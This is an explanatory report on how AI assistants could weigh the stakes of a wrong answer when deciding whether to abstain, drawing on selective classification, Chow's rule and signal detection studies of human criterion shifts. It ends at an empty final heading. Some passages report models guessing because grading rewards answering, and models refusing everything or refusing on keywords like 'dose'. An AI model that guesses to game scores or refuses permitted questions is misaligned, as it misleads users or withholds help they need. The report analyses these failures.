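# Can AI assistants infer what is at stake and adjust when they decline to answer?

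## What it means to answer according to the stakes

AI assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject and get some of them wrong. When an assistant might be wrong, it can instead say that it does not know. Machine-learning researchers study this choice under the names selective prediction and abstention. Most of that work has focused on how likely the answer is to be right. How serious a mistake would be matters just as much, and it varies from one user to the next.

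Suppose an assistant is asked how many milligrams are in a grain, the old apothecaries' unit of weight, and has an answer with an 80% chance of being right. If a team at a pub quiz is asking, the assistant should give its answer, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. If a programmer is asking, and is about to send a unit converter to colleagues who will build on it, the choice between answering and declining is close. A wrong figure would probably be caught in testing and waste an afternoon, while looking it up takes a few minutes. If a nurse is asking, with an old prescription written in grains and a syringe ready, there is a one in five chance that the answer would lead to the wrong dose. The assistant should say that it is not sure enough and tell the nurse to call the pharmacy, which can settle the question.

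Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a wrong answer loses nothing at the pub quiz, 3 points for the programmer and 99 for the nurse. The assistant knows the same amount about grains in each case, so its confidence is the same, say 80%. Answering then earns an average of 0.8 points at the quiz, 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 for the programmer, and 0.8 − 0.2 × 99 = −19 for the nurse, so silence scores better only in the nurse's case.

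### The terms

In this report, abstention means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. For example, an assistant that replies "I don't know" to three of ten questions has abstained three times.

In a particular use, the stakes are the gain from a correct answer, the loss from a wrong one and any loss from not answering. For the programmer they are 1, −3 and 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that OpenAI only ranks these outcomes for its models, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits the programmer and the nurse equally well, but they need different replies, so the sizes of the stakes matter as well as their order. Scoring no answer as 0 is also a convention that doesn't always hold. If the pharmacy is shut and the patient cannot wait,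 not answering might score −30, and an answer worth −19 would then be better than none.

Confidence is a model's estimate that its answer is correct. Researchers read it from the model's words ("I'm 80% sure"), from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, or from its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If an assistant gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident, and the programmer's expected gain of 0.2 points was really an expected loss of 0.6.

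A well-calibrated assistant can still make poor choices about which questions to answer. If it gets 74 questions in 100 right and reports 74% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives it no way to choose which questions to decline. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability, which psychologists who use signal detection theory call sensitivity.

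Two more measures apply when an assistant answers only some questions. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines both formally by pairing a classifier *f* with a selection function *g*. For each input *x*, *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system gives its prediction and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the average value of *g*, and selective risk is the average loss over the inputs where *g* is 1.

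Suppose that an assistant would get 74 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It answers only the 60 on which it is surest and gets 54 of those right. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 6 in 60, or 10%, down from 26%. It has also thrown away 20 correct answers, because half of the 40 questions it declined would have come out right. Whether that was a good trade depends on the setting:

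| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score at the quiz (penalty 0) | Score for code (penalty 3) | Score for doses (penalty 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 74 | 26 | 74 | −4 | −2,500 |
| Answer the 60 surest | 54 | 6 | 54 | 36 | −540 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each policy scores best in one column. The bottom row is the always-abstain baseline, the score of a policy that never answers. At a penalty of 99, this baseline is surprisingly hard to beat, because the assistant would have to find questions it is more than 99% likely to get right and answer only those.

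Engineers often set a target instead of assigning a penalty to each kind of error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. One is to cap the selective risk and maximize coverage; the other is to set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Engineers still have to choose the cap or the minimum, and a 10% cap on risk that suits the programmer would be reckless on the ward.

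### What abstention is not

The literature uses "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts any refusal to answer as abstention and sorts the grounds for refusing into the question itself, the model's knowledge and human values. The nurse's case concerns only the model's knowledge.

Refusing a harmful request belongs under human values, though the reply can look much like one that declines for lack of knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched prompts around requests such as how to find someone's phone number. When the person is fictional, the model should decline because there is nothing to know. When the person is real and the number is private, it should decline because it ought not to help. OpenAI (2025) also distinguishes the two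 risks in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies for the assistant's own errors, and refusal or a safer partial reply as the response to harmful instructions. If the assistant were surer of its facts, it would no longer have a reason to turn the nurse away, but greater accuracy would not excuse handing over a private number and, if anything, would make doing so worse.

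Other questions can't be answered, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of such questions, gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the assistant should ask for it. Other categories include questions with false premises, questions that depend on personal opinion, and questions about events too recent for the model's training data. An assistant can notice the missing weight by reading the question carefully. But the nurse's question about grains is complete and has a definite answer, so an assistant could catch every defect of this sort and still give the nurse a figure that it should have withheld.

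Hedging is harder to set apart. An assistant can answer and say how sure it is. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives medical examples, from being "fairly sure" of a diagnosis to giving it a 60% chance and naming two alternatives. Hedging like this is often the most useful reply, since it lets the reader weigh consequences that the assistant doesn't know about. But it leaves the decision to the reader, and a hurried reader may take the figure and skip the caveat.

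Studies differ in how they classify hedged replies. The grading instructions of *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that uses physics questions about videos, count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, because the model has committed itself. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention to include communicating "uncertainty or caveats", so the same sentence might count as an abstention under their definition. Wen and colleagues have a middle category, partial abstention, for replies that disclaim an answer and then offer one. Abstention rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. The *TRAPSBench* rule suits questions about stakes better, since a nurse who reads a hedged figure has still received a figure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede that sorting every reply into correct, wrong or "I don't know"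 is a false trichotomy, but defend it as an improvement on scoring that makes no allowance for doubt.

### Four steps

Answering according to the stakes takes four steps. The assistant has to

1. read the costs, from the prompt or from the situation;
2. turn them into a threshold, the probability of being correct above which answering pays (for a penalty of λ points it is λ/(1+λ));
3. estimate its own chance of being right;
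4. compare the two numbers and act on the result.

In the nurse's case, the assistant must first recognize that the figure will go straight into a syringe and that a wrong one could do serious harm. A penalty of 99 gives a threshold of 99%. The assistant has an 80% chance of being right, well below the threshold, so it declines. In the programmer's case, the threshold is 75%, so the same 80% is just enough for it to answer.

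Other researchers divide the task similarly. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) separates answering the question, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements for following a stated threshold: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. Neither paper lists a separate step for working out the stakes from the situation, because in both studies the prompt supplies the scoring rule.

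Suppose the assistant does give the nurse its figure. It may have missed that a patient was involved. It may have noticed the patient but still set its threshold for answering at 60%. It may have put its chance of being right at 99.5%, a bad estimate that would have justified answering if it were correct. Or it may have correctly judged that it had an 80% chance of being right and needed 99%, but answered anyway because its training had rewarded answering. The nurse sees the same figure in all four cases, but the failures need largely different remedies. Better calibration, for example, would fix the third but not the fourth.

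A refusal can just as easily mislead us about whether a model is responding to the stakes. The model may refuse the nurse's question because the word "dose" appears in the prompt, without estimating anything. It may also refuse everyone, and as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but gives no answers. Moon also warns experimenters that telling a model it may abstain can by itself raise the abstention rate, whatever threshold they give with that instruction.

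So the abstention rate alone shows little about how well an assistant chooses which questions to decline. The assistant in the table declined the 40 questions in 100 on which it was least sure. Another assistant with the same knowledge could decline 40 at random. It would get about 44 of the remaining 60 right and 16 wrong, and its selective risk would stay at 26%, the same as if it had answered every question. At the programmer's penalty of 3, it would score slightly below zero, compared with 36 for the assistant in the table.

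A better test changes the stakes and keeps the questions fixed. Moon shows that if a model's beliefs about its answers do not shift with the threshold, coverage cannot rise as the threshold rises, and the model cannot answer a question at 90% that it declined at 75%. A model that breaks either rule is not following the threshold. But a model can keep both rules without following the threshold, for example by never answering, so the experimenter also has to check which questions it answers and how often it gets them right.

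### Stated and unstated stakes

Stated stakes are written into the prompt as points, penalties, a ratio of penalties or a required level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues call a question with its scoring rule attached an open rubric. In one of their examples, the model is told that a correct answer receives 1 point and an incorrect one −1, so it should abstain when its confidence is below 50%. If the scoring rule is hidden, the rubric is closed. Unstated stakes are those a model would have to infer from the user, the task or the setting, as with the nurse, who doesn't specify that a wrong answer loses 99 points.

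There are therefore two questions: whether models follow stated stakes, and whether they infer unstated ones. The wording of a prompt determines how many of the four steps a test covers. If the prompt tells the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, the first two steps are already done. If the prompt states a penalty, only the first is done, and the model must still calculate the confidence threshold. If the stakes are unstated, the model must do all four steps, and a failure could come from any of them.

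A model might apply a stated penalty faultlessly but fail to detect that it is talking to a nurse. Another could have learned from human writing that people are careful about doses and careless about trivia, and so become more cautious in a hospital without computing anything, yet not respond to a stated penalty of "−99" in the prompt. A model could also be equally cautious in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises training methods that reward correct answers, penalise errors and allow abstention because they build in a fixed risk preference, which cannot adapt to what a particular user requires.

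Stated stakes are far easier to test because the prompt includes the scoring rules. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a confidence threshold instead, even an arbitrary one. In their 2026 paper, they acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold, so closed rubrics, which leave the scoring rules out of the prompt, are closer to ordinary use. They add that, with suitable scores, closed rubrics could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. But someone has to set those scores, and few people could say how many times less damage a made-up expansion of an acronym does than a made-up load limit for a lift, to use the paper's example. A model that loses marks on such a test may only have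 weighed the error differently from the examiner.

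## How costs determine the threshold

Let *p* be the assistant's chance of being right. A correct answer gains *G* points, a wrong one loses *L*, and abstaining is worth *A*, which can be positive, zero or negative. Answering then earns *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and the assistant should answer when this exceeds *A*. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

answer when *p* > (*L* + *A*) / (*G* + *L*)

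The numerator is how much better abstaining is than a wrong answer, and the denominator is how much better a right answer is than a wrong one. So the threshold is where abstaining falls on a scale from a wrong answer (0) to a right one (1). It is close to 0 when abstaining is nearly as bad as a wrong answer and close to 1 when abstaining is nearly as good as a right one.

For the nurse, *G* is 1 and *L* is 99. With *A* at 0, the threshold is 99%. With the pharmacy shut, *A* is −30 and the threshold falls to (99 − 30)/100, or 69%, which is why 80% confidence was enough in that case. If a pharmacist picks up the phone at once, *A* might be 0.5, because the nurse will soon have the right dose anyway, and the threshold rises to 99.5%. The threshold always falls when abstaining does harm, so an assistant that assumes abstaining is harmless will be too cautious whenever someone urgently needs a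 reply.

### Converting between scales

Experimenters express these costs as scores in several ways. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). Kalai and colleagues mostly give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Here *L* is 0 and *A* is *t*, so the threshold is *t*. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores the same three outcomes 1 − *t*, −*t* and 0, which also makes the threshold *t*.

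These are the same incentive in different units. The programmer's scores are 1 for a right answer, 0 for silence and −3 for a wrong answer. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 3 and 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Neither step changes whether answering or staying silent has the higher average score.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Threshold, or equivalent credit for abstaining (*t*) | Odds of being right at which answering breaks even | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
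|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 | −1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99 to 1 | −19 |

To go from a threshold back to a penalty, compute *t*/(1 − *t*). (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. Their own formula gives 3.)

The same gap between two policies is 1 + λ times as large in penalty points as in abstention credit. Moon reports one such gap, at a threshold of 0.9, as 0.006 on the credit scale and 0.063 on the penalty scale. The choice of scale therefore matters when averaging results over several thresholds, because the penalty scale gives far more weight to the high ones.

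Wang and colleagues also derive the loss from a bad decision, which in penalty points is 1 + λ times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. Refusing the programmer at 80% confidence loses 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points, while answering the nurse at 80% loses 100 × 0.19 = 19. Even at 95% confidence, answering the nurse loses 4 points. Small errors in confidence therefore matter much more for the nurse than for the programmer.

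### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". *L* and *A* are then both 0, so the threshold is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes, because some possible answer has at least a small chance of being correct and abstaining always scores 0. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

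This grading is fine where errors do no harm, but developers also use the scores to choose which models and training methods to keep, and then release the resulting models to programmers and nurses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

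They also tried a simple safeguard against made-up answers, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. But with 1 point off for each error, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Those figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. The safeguard lost 7 correct answers per hundred questions but avoided 30 wrong ones, which improves the score at any penalty above roughly a quarter of a point. The other three models they tested, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, also lost accuracy and gained on the penalised score.

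Examiners faced this problem with human candidates long ago. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper lists several exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, or once did, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the marking scheme, so they can work out when a guess is worth making. For the same reason, the paper proposes stating the threshold in a model's prompt.

### Chow's rule

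In 1970, C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, published the general rule for using costs to decide when a machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) restate the rule in modern terms in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The designer assigns a loss to every possible mistake and a fixed cost to rejection. For each input, the machine finds the prediction with the smallest expected loss. It gives that prediction if the expected loss is below the cost of rejection, and otherwise rejects the input.

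If every mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs ε, the expected loss from answering is the chance of being wrong, 1 − *p*, so the machine answers when *p* is above 1 − ε. The programmer's stakes correspond to an ε of 0.25 and the nurse's to an ε of 0.01.

Chow's rule also covers mistakes of different sizes, which a threshold on *p* alone does not. A grain is about 65 milligrams. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of this figure and puts the other 20% on 60 milligrams. A mistake would then change the dose only slightly. If the 20% were on 650 milligrams instead, a mistake would be a tenfold error. The expected harm is far greater in the second case, so the assistant could reasonably answer in the first and abstain in the second, even though its confidence is the same. Experiments on language models usually grade all errors alike, so *p* is enough there.

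The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities can worsen the trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is overconfident about medicines but not about code would do better with a stricter cut-off for medicines, even if the penalty were the same for both.

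### Risk-coverage curves

A threshold sets one level of caution. To see every level at once, researchers plot selective risk (the error rate among the questions a model answers) against coverage (the share of questions it answers). El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off and set out to find which combinations of the two a system can reach. To draw the curve, researchers sort a model's answers from most to least confident, then accept progressively more of them and record the error rate at each stage.

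Take the assistant from the earlier example, which would get 74 of 100 questions right. Suppose its questions fall into five groups of 20, with chances of being right of 95%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 40%. The table gives the running results as it accepts one group after another:

| Last group accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 5% | 18 | 16 |
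| 90% | 40% | 7.5% | 34 | 28 |
| 85% | 60% | 10% | 48 | 36 |
| 60% | 80% | 17.5% | 52 | 24 |
| 40% | 100% | 26% | 48 | −4 |

The coverage and risk columns depend only on the assistant, but the best stopping point also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and the assistant scores highest by accepting the first four groups. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%, and it scores highest by accepting only the first three.

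Moon shows that, for any point on the curve, the gain per question over always abstaining is coverage × (accuracy − *t*) on the credit scale, where accuracy is measured only on the questions answered. At 60% coverage and a penalty of 3, the gain is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.09, or 0.36 in penalty points, which is the 36 per hundred in the table. At 80% coverage, accuracy is 82.5%, which is still above the threshold, and the policy scores 24 points more than always abstaining. But the last 20 answers lower the score by 12, so beating the baseline doesn't prove that a model's threshold is in the right place.

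At the low-risk end of the curve, a system may be able to answer very few questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener study the extreme case of a classifier that must never make a mistake, in problems where a perfect rule exists and the classifier has to learn it from examples. They prove that, even for simple linear classifiers, some distributions of data force such a system to decline every case. On more favorable distributions, it can still answer a useful share. An assistant facing the nurse's penalty of 99 is close to this extreme, and whether it can do better than always declining depends heavily on the questions it gets.

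### Capping the error rate instead

Setting a penalty means measuring errors and non-answers in the same units, which engineers often can't do. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a self-driving system that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver. It is hard to say how many needless handovers would be as bad as one crash, so it is easier to cap the error rate at, say, 1%.

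The paper shows how to do this with a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples. The method ranks the examples by confidence and searches for a cut-off at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate is just below the target. The bound holds with a chosen probability, which was 99.9% in the experiments. One network sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% of new photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%.

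Franc and colleagues prove that minimising cost, capping the error rate and fixing the coverage all lead to the same form of rule, which ranks inputs by their expected loss and accepts those below a cut-off. When the aim is to minimise cost, the costs alone determine the cut-off. When the error rate is capped, the cut-off also depends on what other questions the system receives, because the cap applies to the average error. Easy questions lower that average and allow the system to answer some risky ones.

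In the table, a 10% cap on errors lets the assistant answer the first three groups, although it gets 15% of the third wrong. If we add 60 very easy questions that it always gets right, it can also answer the fourth group, where it is wrong 40% of the time, and still make only 14 errors in 140 answers, exactly 10%. At the programmer's penalty of 3, those 20 extra answers lose 12 points. The cap allows them only because easy questions were added elsewhere, even though the 20 questions and the penalty for getting them wrong are unchanged.

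A cap on the error rate suits a setting where someone is accountable for the overall rate and the mix of questions is stable, but it is a poor way to decide whether to answer this nurse's question.

### When a ranking is enough

A single fixed threshold can work if the assistant's confidence ranks the questions correctly, even if the confidence values are inaccurate. Suppose the assistant is overconfident and reports 99.5%, 98%, 95%, 85% and 70% for the five groups. A developer with labelled examples and a penalty of 3 can try different cut-offs, find that the score peaks when the assistant answers only above a reported 90%, and earn the full 36 points. The 90% cut-off works because it separates the third group from the fourth, even though it is not a real probability. This is why *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* can use a network's raw output scores even though some researchers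 doubt that they are meaningful probabilities.

This no longer works when the stakes change from one query to the next, because the assistant must then compare its confidence with a threshold computed from the penalty. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. The assistant reports 85% confidence on the fourth group, so it answers that group too and scores 24 points instead of 36. At a penalty of 99, the threshold is 99%. The assistant reports 99.5% confidence on the first group, so it answers those 20 questions. It gets 19 right and one wrong and scores −80, whereas declining to answer them would have scored 0.

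The developer could tune a separate cut-off for each penalty, which is practical for two or three known uses. For a general assistant, whose users may have any stakes, it makes more sense to correct the confidence itself, so that a reported 85% becomes 60%. The same corrected figures then work for every penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* does this by fitting a simple curve from a model's raw scores to probabilities on 500 labelled questions, and treats this step as separate from finding a better score or applying the threshold. The correction doesn't change the order of the figures, so it cannot help a model that ranks its answers badly. The calibrated assistant from earlier, which reports 74% for every question, scores 48 at a penalty of 1 and 0 at a penalty of 3, while an assistant that can tell the five groups apart scores 52 and 36.

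The correction also depends on where the labelled questions came from. Moon fitted a correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about subjects from famous to obscure. At a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than never answering. High thresholds are especially hard to check because, in 100 answers, an assistant that is right 99% of the time will make about one error, and one that is right 97% of the time will make about three.

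### When the stakes are uncertain

So far, the penalty for a wrong answer has been known. In ordinary use it often isn't, because the same question can come from people with very different needs. Suppose that 95% of those who ask about grains are students checking their homework, for whom the penalty is 1, and 5% are nurses, for whom it is 99. For everyone, a correct answer is worth 1 and silence is worth 0. The assistant is equally likely to be right whoever asks.

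If it cannot tell them apart, it has to use one policy for both. Its average score for answering is *p* minus (1 − *p*) times the expected penalty, where the expected penalty is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.9. The threshold is therefore 5.9/6.9, or 0.855. At 80% confidence the assistant should decline, even though 19 in 20 of the people asking would have been better off with an answer.

The threshold should be calculated from the expected penalty. Averaging the two thresholds understates the risk because a threshold can't go above 1, however bad the harm. With 0.5 for the student and 0.99 for the nurse, the weighted average is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.52, and the assistant would answer. If the nurse's penalty rose from 99 to 9,999, this average would still round to 0.52, but the expected penalty would rise from 5.9 to about 501, and the correct threshold to 0.998.

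Averaging thresholds would be correct if the gap between a right and a wrong answer were equally large for both people. An experimenter who applies the credit scale, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, to each person separately is making that assumption. Converting between scales is harmless when the decision concerns one person, but when it concerns several, the conversion can make an overdose given by a nurse count no more than a mark lost by a student.

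At 80% confidence, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Students (95%) | Nurses (5%) | Average per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.6 | −19 | −0.38 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer students, decline nurses | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 |

The assistant knows no more about grains in the last row than in the others, and its chance of being right is 80% throughout. It earns the extra 0.57 points only by recognising who is asking, so those points are the value of inferring the stakes in this example. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that if a test's threshold is unstated, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right.

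The value of inferring who is asking depends on the assistant's confidence in its answer. Below 50% it should decline everyone, and above 99% it should answer everyone, so telling nurses from students changes nothing. In between, the gain over the best policy that treats everyone the same is 0.19 points at 60% confidence, peaks at about 0.67 near 85.5%, the threshold for an assistant that can't tell the two groups apart, and falls to 0.20 at 95%.

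The assistant does not have to recognise every nurse, either. Suppose it recognises 90% of nurses and mistakes 10% of students for nurses. It would still earn about 0.42 points per query by answering only the people who look like students. A query that looks like a student's has an expected penalty of about 1.6 and a threshold of 0.61. A query that looks like a nurse's has a threshold of 0.97, even though two thirds of these queries come from students. If the assistant never mistook a student for a nurse, it could miss more than half the nurses and still do better than if it declined every query.

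The assistant could also ask the user a question such as "Is this for a patient?" At 80% confidence, asking is worthwhile if the delay and annoyance lose fewer than 0.57 points, assuming people answer truthfully.

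## How people shift their criterion when payoffs change

Psychologists have studied this kind of choice in people since the 1950s, usually with far simpler questions than the nurse's. In a typical experiment, a listener hears a burst of noise and says whether it contained a faint tone. The experimenter pays for right answers or charges for wrong ones, then changes the payments and checks whether the listener becomes more or less willing to say yes. Because the experimenter knows which bursts contained a tone and what each mistake costs, they can calculate the best policy and measure how far the listener falls short of it.

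### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory treats the listener's evidence for a tone in each burst as a single number, *x*. Noise varies, so *x* varies too, even when the tone is the same. The simplest version of the theory assumes that *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that adding a tone moves the whole curve up the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves is *d′* ("d-prime"), the listener's sensitivity. If we measure *x* from the midpoint between the centres, the curve for plain noise is centred at −*d′*/2 and the curve for a tone at +*d′*/2. The curves overlap, so some bursts of plain noise sound more like a tone than some real tones do.

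The listener says yes whenever *x* is above a criterion, *c*. Saying yes to a tone is a hit, saying yes to plain noise is a false alarm, and saying no to a tone is a miss. An experimenter can't observe *x*, but can count the responses and work backwards from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A listener who says yes to 84% of tones and 16% of plain noise has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. Suppose the listener later says yes to 67% of tones and 6% of plain noise. Then *d′* is still 2, so the listener can tell tones from noise as well as before, but *c* has risen to about 0.55, which means the listener needs stronger evidence before saying yes.

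To find the best criterion, we need the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a given *x* is with a tone than without one. It equals the ratio of the heights of the two curves at *x*, which works out as e raised to the power *d′x*. The listener earns the most on average by saying yes when this ratio is above

β = [*P*(noise) / *P*(tone)] × [(*V*(correct no) − *V*(false alarm)) / (*V*(hit) − *V*(miss))]

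where *P* is how often each kind of burst occurs and *V* is what each outcome is worth. The best criterion is then *c* = ln β / *d′*. As *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out, the effects of base rates and payoffs on this criterion simply add up.

Suppose half the bursts contain a tone, right answers earn nothing, a miss loses 1 point and a false alarm loses 3. The base rates cancel out and β is 3, so the criterion should be ln 3/*d′*, or 1.10/*d′*, above the midpoint. For a listener with a *d′* of 2, that is 0.55. Over 100 tones and 100 bursts of plain noise, a criterion at the midpoint gives an average of 15.9 misses and 15.9 false alarms, for a loss of 63.5 points. Moving it to 0.55 raises the misses to 32.6 but cuts the false alarms to 6.1, which reduces the loss to 50.8 points.

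A listener with a *d′* of 1 has to move the criterion twice as far, to 1.10, and should then say yes to only 27% of the tones. This listener would lose 89 points, compared with 100 for never saying yes and 123 for staying at the midpoint. So listeners with worse hearing should change their behaviour more when payoffs change, but they have less to gain over always saying no.

With equal base rates, a likelihood ratio of 3 means a 75% chance that there was a tone, which is the programmer's threshold again.

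### How far people move

People move their criterion in the right direction but usually not far enough. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) describe this pattern in two early experiments, by Green in 1960 and by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall in 1961. Subjects in both strayed from the best cut-off towards using the two responses about equally often. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, review the decades of experiments that followed and report the same general result, both when experimenters change the payoffs and when they change how often each stimulus appears. Psychologists call this "conservative" criterion placement, meaning that the criterion stays too close to the neutral point, which can make a person either too cautious or too rash.

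People usually fall further short of the optimal criterion when payoffs change than when base rates do. Healy and Kubovy showed this with a task that depends very little on eyesight or hearing. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (Healy and Kubovy, 1977), people saw a five-digit number and judged whether it was the height of a man or a woman. They shifted their criterion in the predicted direction when one sex became more common. In 1981, Healy and Kubovy also varied the payoffs. The criterion fell between neutral and optimal in both cases, but it was closer to optimal with unequal base rates than with unequal payoffs, even though the optimal criterion was the same.

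Most of the evidence suggests that people shift their criterion too little. It also suggests that they do worse as payoffs become more extreme, and worse when errors lose points than when errors merely earn none, even if the best criterion is the same. Some results differ. Rahnev and Denison note that Green and Swets, whose 1966 book established signal detection theory in psychology, found that people adjusted better to payoffs than to base rates, the reverse of the usual result. Some later experiments found that people relied too much on base rates, and two monkeys trained over a very large number of sessions shifted their criterion too far in response to payoffs.

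Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, provide figures from a much larger group than these experiments usually have. They recruited 319 people online and showed them two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85. The task was to choose the square with more dots. A right answer normally earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials, a message said that one side would pay 3 points if it was correct. On others, the message said that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Both messages call for a β of 3. Some people were excluded from each condition for inattention or unusable data, which left about 170 to 180 for each row below. The table gives the median results when the message favoured the left side:

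| Message | When shown | Actual criterion | Best criterion | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays 3 points | Before the dots | 0.19 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Left pays 3 points | After the dots | 0.30 | 0.73 | 41% |
| Left is 3 times as likely | Before the dots | 0.58 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Left is 3 times as likely | After the dots | 0.75 | 0.95 | 79% |

When the message favoured the right, people moved 31% to 34% of the way if it was about rewards and 70% to 74% if it was about likelihoods. These percentages are approximate because each is one median divided by another, but the gap between the two kinds of message is far too large for that to matter. For a typical volunteer, a criterion of 0.19 corresponds to a β of about 1.35, so people who were told that one side paid three times as much behaved as if it paid about a third more. They chose the low-paying side once they were about 57%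 sure of it, but they should have waited until they were 75% sure.

The side that people were told was three times as likely was correct on only 66% of trials, because the experimenters wanted enough trials on which the message was wrong. At that frequency, the best criterion in the third row would be about 0.46, and people shifted their criterion beyond that. But they received no feedback after each answer, so they had little information except what they had been told.

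The volunteers also rated their confidence in a separate set of trials, with "high" defined as a 75% to 100% chance of being right. This definition stated the threshold that the reward message only implied. The median criterion was 0.73 on one side and 0.82 on the other, below the optimum, which the paper puts at 2.00 or more for these judgements. But people shifted their criterion much further when given the required level of confidence than when given payoffs from which they could have worked it out.

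The messages changed from trial to trial, so people can evidently adjust their criterion one decision at a time. Adjusting may be harder when different criteria apply at once. Rahnev and Denison describe experiments in which observers had to watch for bright and faint targets together. The observers seemed to use one compromise criterion for both, even though they knew which kind might appear in each place. Researchers have since questioned whether such experiments can reliably estimate the criterion.

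### Why people move too little

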